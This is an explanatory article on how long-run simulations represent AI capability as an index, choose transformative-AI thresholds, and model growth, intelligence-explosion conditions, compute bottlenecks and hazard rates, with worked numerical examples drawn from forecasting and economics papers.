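# AI capability thresholds in long-run simulations: how growth is modelled and how a transformative threshold is chosen

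## How a model represents AI capability and a threshold

Many simulations of the long-run future represent artificial intelligence as a single number, which measures how capable the best AI systems are at a given time. The number grows from year to year, and when it passes a set threshold, machines take over research, output grows faster, or a catastrophe becomes possible in the simulation. Economists build such models to study growth and employment. AI forecasters use them to estimate when AI will reach the threshold, and researchers who study catastrophic risk use them to compare policies for slowing AI development. The simulated period may last eighteen months or several centuries.

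The level that gets most attention is transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term goes back to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which also offered the agricultural revolution as a yardstick. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people misunderstood the original wording. Other definitions exist. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, reserves the term for AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans.

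### The parts of a threshold model

The capability index, C, is a number that represents AI capability. A modeller gives it a starting value, C₀, and a growth rule, which is an equation for how fast C rises. The threshold, C*, is the value at which something important changes, and the crossing time, T, is the first date on which C reaches C*. The modeller also has to specify what changes after the crossing, which varies more between models than any other part.

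Statisticians have used the same structure for decades in what they call first-hitting-time models. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, describe two components, a process that changes over time and a boundary that it may reach. In one of their examples, an industrial strike, the process is the distance between the positions of management and labour, and the strike ends when that distance first reaches zero. In a model of AI capability, the process is an index that rises towards a threshold instead of falling to one, but the same mathematics applies.

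*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) represents AI capability as an index, where 0 is today's capability and 1 is the limit of the current research paradigm. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, here broad competence across a set of economically or scientifically relevant tasks) is placed at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI, much stronger performance on the same tests) at 0.8. Burtsev chose these two values rather than deriving them from the model's equations, and calls them illustrative. The growth rule then determines how long the index takes to reach 0.5.

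### Effective compute and logarithmic scales

Capability has no obvious unit, and the most common substitute is effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a developer trains on ten times as much computation as before, with algorithms that need only a third as much of it for the same result, effective compute rises thirtyfold. In *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the world economy by the research group Epoch AI, a software term measures how many "effective" operations each raw arithmetic operation is worth. The term starts at 1 and grows with research spending. Thomas Kwa uses the same product in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In Kwa's model, computation is growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency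 fivefold at the start of 2026, so effective compute is growing thirteenfold a year.

Numbers that grow by multiplication soon become hard to read on an ordinary scale, so modellers use logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, steps of equal length multiply a number by the same factor, so the step from 1 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 10,000. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten. An index that grows by the same percentage every year appears as a straight line on this scale, and the time it takes to reach the threshold is the distance to the threshold divided by the slope of the line.

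Researchers can count chips and operating hours fairly well, but they have to infer the software factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year by one method, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 4.8, and progress at the frontier of algorithmic quality at 2.7-fold, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that estimates of efficiency progress across the wider literature disagree by an order of magnitude. There may also be no single factor that applies at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain from a better algorithm as a function of how much computation the developer uses, so an improvement can help a lot in a large training run and little in a small one. If so, a simulation that multiplies computation by a single efficiency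 number gets the product wrong at some scales.

Tadepalli's deeper objection to a single index of research ability is that it makes enough weak researchers always equal a strong one, so a large enough group of first-year students would do better AI research than a leading scientist in the field. Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the output per unit of computation on those tasks. Growth in efficiency alone eventually stalls on the tasks that still need people, while growth in capability alone spreads a fixed stock of computation over more and more tasks. A simulation with a single index can cross its threshold through efficiency alone, with millions of efficient copies of a system that still cannot do the tasks the threshold was meant to represent. This seems a serious objection when the threshold concerns what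 AI can do, and a milder one when it concerns only the total quantity of AI labour.

### Three growth rules

Most growth rules in these models are variants of three basic rules. In each, g is the growth rate when the capability index C is small. For example, if C starts at 1, the threshold is 100 and g is 0.5 a year, C at first grows by a factor of about 1.65 each year.

| Growth rule | Equation | Crossing time T | T in the example |
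|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dC/dt = gC | ln(C*/C₀) / g | 9.2 years |
| Logistic, with ceiling K | dC/dt = gC(1 − C/K) | ln[C*(K − C₀) / (C₀(K − C*))] / g, if K is above C* | 9.4 years if K = 1,000; 14.0 if K = 110; never if K = 90 |
| Accelerating | dC/dt = gC^(1+e) | (C₀^(−e) − C*^(−e)) / (ge) | 7.4 years if e = 0.1 |

Under the exponential rule, capability grows at a constant percentage rate. At a continuous growth rate of 0.5 per year, it reaches a threshold of 100 times its starting level in 9.2 years, which is the natural logarithm of 100 (4.6) divided by 0.5. Each tenfold increase in the threshold adds another 4.6 years.

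The logistic rule adds a ceiling, K, the highest value the index can reach. The bracket (1 − C/K) is close to 1 while C is small and falls to zero as C approaches K. A ceiling ten times higher than the threshold delays the crossing by only about ten weeks. A ceiling 10 percent above the threshold (K = 110) delays it by almost five years, to fourteen years from the start, and a ceiling 10 percent below (K = 90) means it never happens. It is hard to know whether data can reveal a ceiling in advance because, as *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) illustrates, an S-curve and an exponential fitted to the same capability record can give completely different long-term forecasts.

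The time taken to reach the threshold depends on how the index slows down as well as on its ceiling. In GATE, the slowdown in hardware and software efficiency depends on the logarithmic distance to the maximum, so growth begins to slow at once rather than only near the ceiling. In the worked example, with g at 0.5 and a ceiling of 1,000, this form of slowdown puts the crossing at 15.2 years, compared with 9.4 for the ordinary logistic. With a ceiling of 110, it puts the crossing at almost 37 years. Two modellers who agree on today's growth, the threshold and the ceiling could therefore still differ by a couple of decades because they model the slowdown differently.

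Under the accelerating rule, the percentage growth rate rises with the index itself. This is the natural choice for anyone who thinks that better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. With e = 0.1, the growth rate climbs from 0.5 at the start to 0.79 at the threshold, and the index crosses the threshold 1.8 years earlier than under the exponential rule. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the solution of this equation and shows that the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. In the table's notation, that date is C₀^(−e) / (ge), which is year 20 in the example. The exponential rule is the special case in which e is zero and the index remains finite at every date.

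Tadepalli points out that the level of technology has no natural units. A modeller who measures capability by the square of C gets a growth rate of 1.0 and a threshold of 10,000, but the same crossing time of 9.2 years. A more elaborate rescaling can even turn the accelerating curve into an exponential one. Whether progress is accelerating therefore depends on both the index and its scale, and a modeller can't safely combine a threshold from one index with a growth rate from another.

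### Why long horizons magnify errors

After five years of the worked example, the exponential index and the logistic index with K = 1,000 are both at 12, and the accelerating index is at 18. An observer with noisy data might struggle to tell the three apart. After fifteen years, the logistic index is at roughly 640, the exponential index at roughly 1,800 and the accelerating index at a little over a million.

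Even when the rule is right, an error in the rate compounds in the same way. The two estimates of algorithmic progress above, 3.5-fold and 2.7-fold a year, give results that differ by a factor of about 1.3 after one year, 13 after ten years and 2,400 after thirty.

Burtsev's scenarios illustrate how much the growth rule can change the timing when the thresholds are fixed. Without feedback from AI to AI research, the index reaches AGI after 24 years and ASI after 96. Burtsev chose the 24-year figure to fall broadly within the range of expert surveys. The remaining rows differ only in the strength of the feedback.

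| Strength of feedback in Burtsev's model | Years to AGI (0.5) | Years to ASI (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The later threshold moves by 91 years and the earlier one by less than 20, because feedback has longer to compound on the way to 0.8. As Burtsev says, no direct measurement yet establishes how strong the feedback is, so the table demonstrates sensitivity and is not a forecast. Forecasting models are sensitive too. Kwa found that one parameter in the AI Futures Model, a much larger model of AI development, could move its date for a coding-automation milestone from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether the length of tasks that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially.

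The accelerating rule has had one long test outside AI. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to 24 estimates of world population over two millennia and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, found that the curve tracked the real population until the 1990s and then rose above it. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the paper gave an error of plus or minus five and a half years. That margin extends to 2032, but it hardly helps the prediction, because for a generation population growth has been falling further below the rate the curve predicts.

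Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objects that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population down. If so, the rule's failure is no embarrassment to von Foerster and his co-authors, but it is still a warning to modellers, because two thousand years of data supported the rule and it kept working for three decades after publication.

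Roodman applied a version of the same rule, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The model fits the data well, and its median date for infinite output is 2047. He suggests that the infinity, which he does not take literally, could mean that output may still rise greatly, with AI the most plausible cause, or that the system could collapse.

### Random variation in the crossing time

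So far each rule has given a single date. Real progress comes in bursts, so many modellers add noise. Each year the logarithm of C rises by g plus a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. The index then deviates from its trend, and each run of the simulation crosses the threshold on a different date.

For the exponential rule, these dates follow an inverse Gaussian distribution. If L is the logarithmic distance to the threshold, ln(C*/C₀), the distribution has a mean of L/g and a shape parameter of L²/s². *Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels* (2026) states these parameters for particles that drift towards a receiver. The variance is Ls²/g³, which agrees with the formula for noise of size 1 in *Two stochastic versions of the Arps curve decline* (2024). That second paper also notes that no explicit distribution is known unless the boundary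 is constant or a straight line, so a modeller who wants noise around a logistic or accelerating path will normally have to estimate the dates from many simulated runs.

In the worked example, L is 4.6 and g is 0.5. With noise of 0.3 a year, the mean crossing time stays at 9.2 years, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 years. About 90% of runs cross between year 6.5 and year 12.5, and the late tail is longer than the early one.

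Errors in the growth rate and the threshold also move the crossing date. If the true growth rate is 0.4 rather than 0.5, the mean crossing time moves to 11.5 years. If the modeller has misplaced the threshold by a factor of ten, the date moves by 4.6 years, which is two and a half times the standard deviation from noise. A tenfold error is ordinary when the index is effective compute and nobody has seen the system in question. A chart that shows noisy runs with one fixed threshold therefore leaves out what may well be most of the uncertainty.

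Noise also means that an index can reach the threshold even if it tends to fall. Lee and Whitmore give the probability that a process ever reaches a boundary when its average drift is away from it. If the index's logarithm fell by an average of 0.01 a year, with the same noise of 0.3, the index would still have a 36 percent chance of eventually reaching 100, though this could take a very long time.

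### Switch, ramp and hazard

A threshold can act as a switch that changes the model's rules when C reaches 100. The simulation might then multiply research productivity by ten, or replace all human labour with machines. A switch is easy to program and explain, and it makes the crossing time the model's most important output. However, any error in C* makes the whole effect happen at the wrong time. Some modellers use more than one threshold. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) has an index A(t) with a first threshold where AI begins to matter economically as a substitute for labour and a second where it can replace almost all labour. The paper studies the interval between them.

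The alternative is a ramp, in which effects grow smoothly around a midpoint. In Kwa's model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The midpoint is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, and a separate parameter sets the steepness. Kwa estimates that going from 50 to 73 percent takes between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold rise in efficiency. In GATE, the automated share stays flat up to one level of effective compute, then rises in a straight line on the same logarithmic scale, reaching 100 percent at a higher level. The distance between the two levels, called the FLOP gap, sets the width of the ramp.

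A ramp spreads the effect over a period instead of starting it on a single date. In the worked example, the ramp could be an S-curve centred on C = 100, with a steepness at which a 2.7-fold rise in C takes the effect from 50 to 73 percent of its final size. The effect would then reach 10 percent after 4.8 years and 90 percent after 13.6. It would be half complete at the crossing time of 9.2 years, but nothing would change suddenly then. Automation of many different tasks probably resembles a ramp more than a switch.

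A model can also replace the threshold with a hazard, a chance per month or per year that some event happens, which rises with capability. The date of the event then varies between runs, and no fixed value of C triggers it. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to C and equals 1 percent when C is 100. The exponential index reaches 100 in year 9.2, when the event has happened in only 2 percent of runs. That share rises to 18 percent by year 13.8 and passes 50 percent in year 16.3.

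*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a model of this kind for the loss of human control over AI. Its index runs from 0 at the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather give up its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, to 1 at AI that dominates top human experts in virtually all cognitive work. At full speed, the index goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Gan sums the hazard over time to get H, then calculates the probability as 1 − exp(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The scenario's 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI Futures Model, corresponds to H = 1.386.

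Gan also separates two sources of danger. State hazard builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in the world. Step hazard builds up with every advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes. In the worked example, where all the hazard is state hazard, halving the growth rate doubles the time spent at each level and raises the chance of the event before C = 100 from 2 to about 4 percent. If all the hazard were step hazard, that chance would not change. Slower development can still help in Gan's model, because researchers can use the extra months to lower the hazard of every later model.

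Modellers can mix these forms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a hazard that rises and then switches off when the index is complete. The reasoning is that an AI able to outdo top experts, if still under control, could help to align its successors. The calibration puts three quarters of the hazard in the second half of the index, which at full speed takes only the last three months, so the danger is most intense just before it is assumed to end. If the danger does not end then, state hazard keeps accumulating at the final level of capability, and only further safety research can reduce it.

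## Growth theory: thresholds that follow from the equations

Growth theory contains thresholds that follow from the equations, whereas Burtsev chose to place AGI at 0.5 and the model would have run just as well with 0.4 or 0.6. Economists have long described research with equations in which a few exponents determine whether progress slows down, holds steady or speeds up without end. Algebra shows where slowing turns into speeding up. When AI does the AI research, the same algebra gives the point at which each improvement starts to bring the next one sooner.

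### The research equation

The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply it to AI software, by which they mean every source of AI progress other than more computation: algorithms, data, fine-tuning and the tools built around a model. Without its constants, their equation is

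dS/dt = L^a C^z S^(1 − b)

Here S is software efficiency, L is research labour, C is the computation available for experiments, and dS/dt is the speed at which software improves.

The exponent a measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If a were 1, doubling the staff would double the speed. Davidson and Houlden's median is 0.3, so doubling the staff raises the speed by only 23 percent. The gain is small partly because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and partly because they also need computation. The exponent z measures how much extra computation helps, and the median values imply that it is also 0.3.

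The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by S gives the percentage growth rate, L^a C^z S^(−b), which falls as software improves unless labour or computation grows. With b at 0.25, their median, each doubling of S lowers the growth rate by 16 percent. If labour grows at a steady rate g_L and computation at g_C, software growth settles at (a·g_L + z·g_C)/b. Steady progress therefore needs a growing research effort, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

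### Partial automation

AI enters the equation through L, well before it can do the whole job. Suppose a project takes 100 days of human work, and AI can do a share f of it in almost no time while people do the rest. If f is 0.5, the people finish in 50 days, and if f is 0.9, they finish in 10. The labour uplift, which is how many times faster people work with AI than without it, is 1/(1 − f). Raising f from 0 to 0.9 multiplies the uplift by ten, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten again. A modeller who sets a threshold at "nearly all tasks" therefore has to specify the share, since 98 percent gives an uplift of 50 and 99 percent gives 100.

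This rule assumes that extra work on one task can never make up for too little work on another. Real research allows some substitution between tasks, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 when no substitution is possible and rises as substitution gets easier. For σ between 0 and 1, Tadepalli shows that research output can rise at most by a factor of (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)), however much AI labour there is. With Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, 90 percent automation (f = 0.9) can raise output by a factor of up to about 370, compared with 10 when σ is 0.

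AI labour also has a limit, because a company has only so many chips to run it on. Research output cannot exceed the sum of human and AI labour. The last column of the table applies Tadepalli's formula to a company whose AI labour is 100 times its human labour.

| Automation share f | Gain in research output, σ = 0, unlimited AI labour | σ = 0.5, unlimited AI labour | σ = 0.5, AI labour 100 times human labour |
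|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 101 |

Progress speeds up by less than these figures. With a at 0.3, ten times as much labour only doubles the speed of software progress. Davidson and Houlden start their simulation with AI that can replace each researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Having 30 copies makes progress 2.8 times as fast. The faster thinking speeds it up by a further factor of 5.5, which is larger because a faster thinker does not duplicate anyone's work. Together, they provide 900 times as much labour but make progress only about 15 times as fast. Estimates of the speed-up based on small surveys of AI researchers were 10, 21 and 28. Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

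### The threshold after full automation

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues argue that full automation does not guarantee such an explosion, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the AI's abilities.

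The research equation shows when Good would be right. If AI does all the research and hardware stays fixed, a company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to S. With S in place of L, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(a − b), and each doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if a is larger than b and longer if it is smaller, so progress keeps accelerating only if the returns parameter, r = a/b, exceeds 1.

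With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 7.5 months, twenty take 11, and the modelled software level becomes infinite just before the end of month 15. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last, so ten doublings take 14 months and twenty take 42. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement, so a simulation in which r is below 1 could still cross a high capability threshold quite soon.

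Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, even though the number of researchers doubles each time. If the second takes only 3 papers and later ones rise in the same proportion, the doublings get shorter, and the lengths of the infinite series add up to only 8 months.

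The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast it does so. Davidson and Houlden's medians, a = 0.3 and b = 0.25, also give r = 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and the equations reach infinity in month 29 instead of month 15. If both exponents were a tenth of those in the first example, they would reach it in year 12. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that comparing past growth in algorithm quality with past growth in research inputs can show whether r exceeds 1, but that a low value of a, which means that research is hard to do in parallel, could still make the acceleration very gradual.

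Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition to any set of feedback loops, including those in which people still do part of the work. They multiply the elasticities around each loop, where an elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 percent, and then add the results for all the loops. Progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds 1. In the equation above, the total is (1 − b) + a, which gives the same threshold. They also try to calibrate the condition with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on one scale. To meet the threshold, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, though it seems to be rising.

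Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation, because some tasks always remain for people. Acceleration requires two ratios to exceed 1. The first compares growth in AI efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold, and is estimated at 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52). The second measures whether AI is taking over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and is estimated at 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22). Tadepalli infers this second ratio from the time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with 50 percent probability, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulated draws. Tadepalli does not treat that figure as a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain, and is more confident that the efficiency ratio is the lower of the two, as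 it is in 80 percent of draws.

### How large r is

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. This definition also applies to human research, so researchers can estimate r from past growth in efficiency and staff, even though nobody has seen fully automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden start from a measured value for image recognition and adjust it in five steps.

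| Step | Adjustment | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition, compared with the number of researchers | | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Gains after the main training run, such as fine-tuning | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers lose the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
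| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

They then allow for an error of a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60 percent chance that r exceeds 1. The starting value and the ratio 9/16 are based on measured trends, but the other steps are mostly judgement. For example, the doubling in the second row is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Without the doubling, the estimate would be about 0.6, well below the threshold of 1.

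The two hardware corrections seem about the right size. With the median exponents, if staff and computation had grown at the same rate, the extra computation would have produced half of past software growth, and r would have to be halved. Davidson and Houlden cut it from 4 to 1.7.

Estimates from other fields vary widely. Forethought reports 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for optimising under constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Tadepalli lists 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses about one third for the economy as a whole and about 5 for semiconductors. The value for AI software seems close enough to 1 that the choice of data can determine whether an estimate falls above or below it.

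Acceleration also depends on how much further software can improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate that, when AI first automates AI research, software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They start by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations in thirty years of learning, and they assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28, a gap of four orders of magnitude, or two to six with uncertainty. They then guess how far human learning falls short of the best possible. The brain gets too little data for its size (a factor of 10 to 100,000), the quality of that data could be higher (3 to 300), and evolution may have missed better learning algorithms (3 to 30). Multiplying these by four similar factors gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, and they lower the top of the range to 10 in case they have counted some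 gains twice.

They call this estimate a massive remaining uncertainty, and it far exceeds any known improvement. The largest gain they cite is two orders of magnitude in three years, for training a system equal to GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The estimate matters because, in their model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit on a logarithmic scale, and progress slows from then on. Overall, they put the chance that software alone produces more than three years of AI progress in one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 percent. They trust these results to one significant figure at most.

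### Scarce computation for experiments

AI researchers need computation to test their ideas, and a million of them may have to wait for the same chips. The research equation only partly captures this constraint, because it multiplies labour by computation, so more labour always helps even if the number of chips never changes. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation is below 1, fixed hardware caps research effort, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if b is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider a negative b fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

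To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computation became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computation. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models. The cost of such experiments has risen faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

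Neither result is secure. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation. They assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which is a particular problem for the version that depends on those experiments.

Forethought offers several replies to the objection. More efficient software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also design experiments better, stop them as soon as the result is clear, and learn more from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need little computation.

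The first reply works only if experiments can stay the same size. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm makes a leading model and a test of it more powerful in equal proportion, so a company that keeps advancing the frontier can't run more frontier-sized tests than before. Using small experiments is a better answer, but it depends heavily on how well their results carry over to large models. Because of the objection, Forethought lowers its best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2.

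### Training time

Training a new generation of AI also takes time, often months for the largest models. Forethought replies that companies can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computation into the model. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and the chance of making three years of progress in one hardly changed.

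Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the objection more precise. The research equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas real AI improves in cycles, each of which takes time. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the cycle lengths add up to a finite total, which requires them to shrink towards zero fast enough. If cycles have a minimum length, even one second, capability stays finite at every date, however much each cycle adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if each cycle adds the square of the current level, the number of digits in the capability index roughly doubles with each cycle.

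Ord thinks a minimum cycle length is likely, and expects growth to speed up until it reaches that minimum, continue at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off. This may matter little for a model with a finite threshold. In the example with r = 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, suppose that each cycle doubles efficiency and takes at least a week. The minimum doesn't affect the first 22 doublings, so software still becomes a million times as efficient after about eleven months. A minimum cycle length therefore rules out the infinity in month 15, but not a threshold that the index crosses earlier.

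### Full automation of the economy

Economists apply similar algebra to output as a whole. Trammell and Korinek set out a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which production consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another. Machines can do some of the tasks, and people must do the rest. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows exponentially, so automation can go on for a very long time without growth speeding up.

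Once production is fully automated, the supply of workers no longer limits output. Output then depends on how many machines there are and how many new ones each can build in a year. If that rate stays constant, output grows exponentially, probably much faster than today. If technology keeps raising it, growth accelerates, and the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero.

Automating research alone has a weaker effect in this model. With economy-wide returns of one third, it raises long-run growth from one third to one half of the population growth rate, possibly after a burst of faster growth as more computation goes into research. An explosion also requires production to depend more on capital. Trammell and Korinek's condition is a/(1 − α) > b, where α is the exponent on capital in production. With returns of one third, α has to exceed two thirds, twice capital's present share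 of income. They also cite an estimate of three fifths for the returns, which corrects for the fall in researchers' average ability as their numbers grow, since copies of the best AI would all be equally able. With that estimate, α only has to exceed 0.4.

Natural resources could hold growth back, but they account for less than 5 percent of income, and Trammell and Korinek conclude that a drag of that size would not prevent a growth explosion if AI automated both production and research. Growth would eventually slow if some resource were irreplaceable. Research might also depend on information that only real economic activity produces, in which case a large population of AI researchers would have to wait for the rest of the economy.

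These wider loops can also help sustain acceleration when software's own r is below 1. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50 percent chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration alone, compared with 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between fields of research with the extra research that higher output pays for. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Requiring r > 1 in software alone is therefore too strict a test for a simulation that runs long enough for companies to build new chip factories.

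## Simulations with the threshold set in training compute

Growth theory describes the conditions under which automated research would speed itself up, but not how capable AI must be to do that research. Some modellers express the required capability in effective compute. They estimate how much a developer would need to train transformative AI, then project when that much will be available.

### The biological anchors report

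The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report on transformative AI (TAI) for Open Philanthropy. According to Epoch AI's visual summary, Cotra treated computation as the key bottleneck, so she could use it as a measurable proxy for AI progress.

Cotra estimated how much computation transformative AI would take by using comparisons from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest anchor was the computation one human brain performs while growing up, and the highest was the computation all animal brains performed over evolutionary history. The main anchors, between these two, assumed a neural network about as powerful as the human brain and estimated how much computation it would take to train. That amount depends on the planning horizon, which is how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well. Cotra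 varied the horizon from seconds to years. With a horizon of an hour, each training example takes 3,600 times as much computation as with a horizon of a second.

Cotra combined the anchors into one probability distribution, giving them 90 percent of the weight and leaving 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Epoch AI later took a central requirement of 10^36.5 operations and a range from 10^33 to 10^41 from this distribution. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train.

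Cotra then projected three trends: the falling price of computation, developers' rising spending on a single training run, and the improvement of algorithms. The forecast for algorithms had the weakest basis. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Cotra admitting to having done "very little research" into it. The main source was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70 percent a year. Cotra chose a lower figure because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody had yet trained a transformative system that they could improve. Such a system might also need progress on several separate problems at once.

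With these inputs, the model gave about a 46 percent chance that enough computation would be available by 2050, and Cotra named 2050 as a median date for transformative AI. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040.

### A requirement with a spread

A probability distribution for the compute requirement implies one for the date when effective compute reaches it. For example, suppose effective compute is 10^28 now and grows tenfold a year, and the requirement is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10^32 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. After two years, effective compute is 10^30, one standard deviation below the centre, so there is a 16 percent chance that it has passed the requirement.

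| Years from now | Chance of having crossed, growing tenfold a year | Chance of having crossed, growing 3.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 7% |
| 4 | 50% | 16% |
| 6 | 84% | 31% |
| 8 | 98% | 50% |
| 12 | over 99% | 84% |

If training compute grows 3.2-fold a year instead of tenfold, it adds half as many orders of magnitude each year, so the waits double. The chance of having crossed the threshold reaches 50 percent after eight years instead of four, and 84 percent after twelve instead of six.

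Each run of a simulation should draw one requirement at the start and keep it, because the true requirement doesn't change from year to year. A modeller should also revise the distribution as time passes. If effective compute reaches 10^32 in year four and transformative AI has not arrived, that rules out the lower half of the distribution, and the chance of a crossing in the next two years rises from 34 percent to 68 percent. This assumes the distribution is right, but a long wait is also a reason to suspect that its centre was too low.

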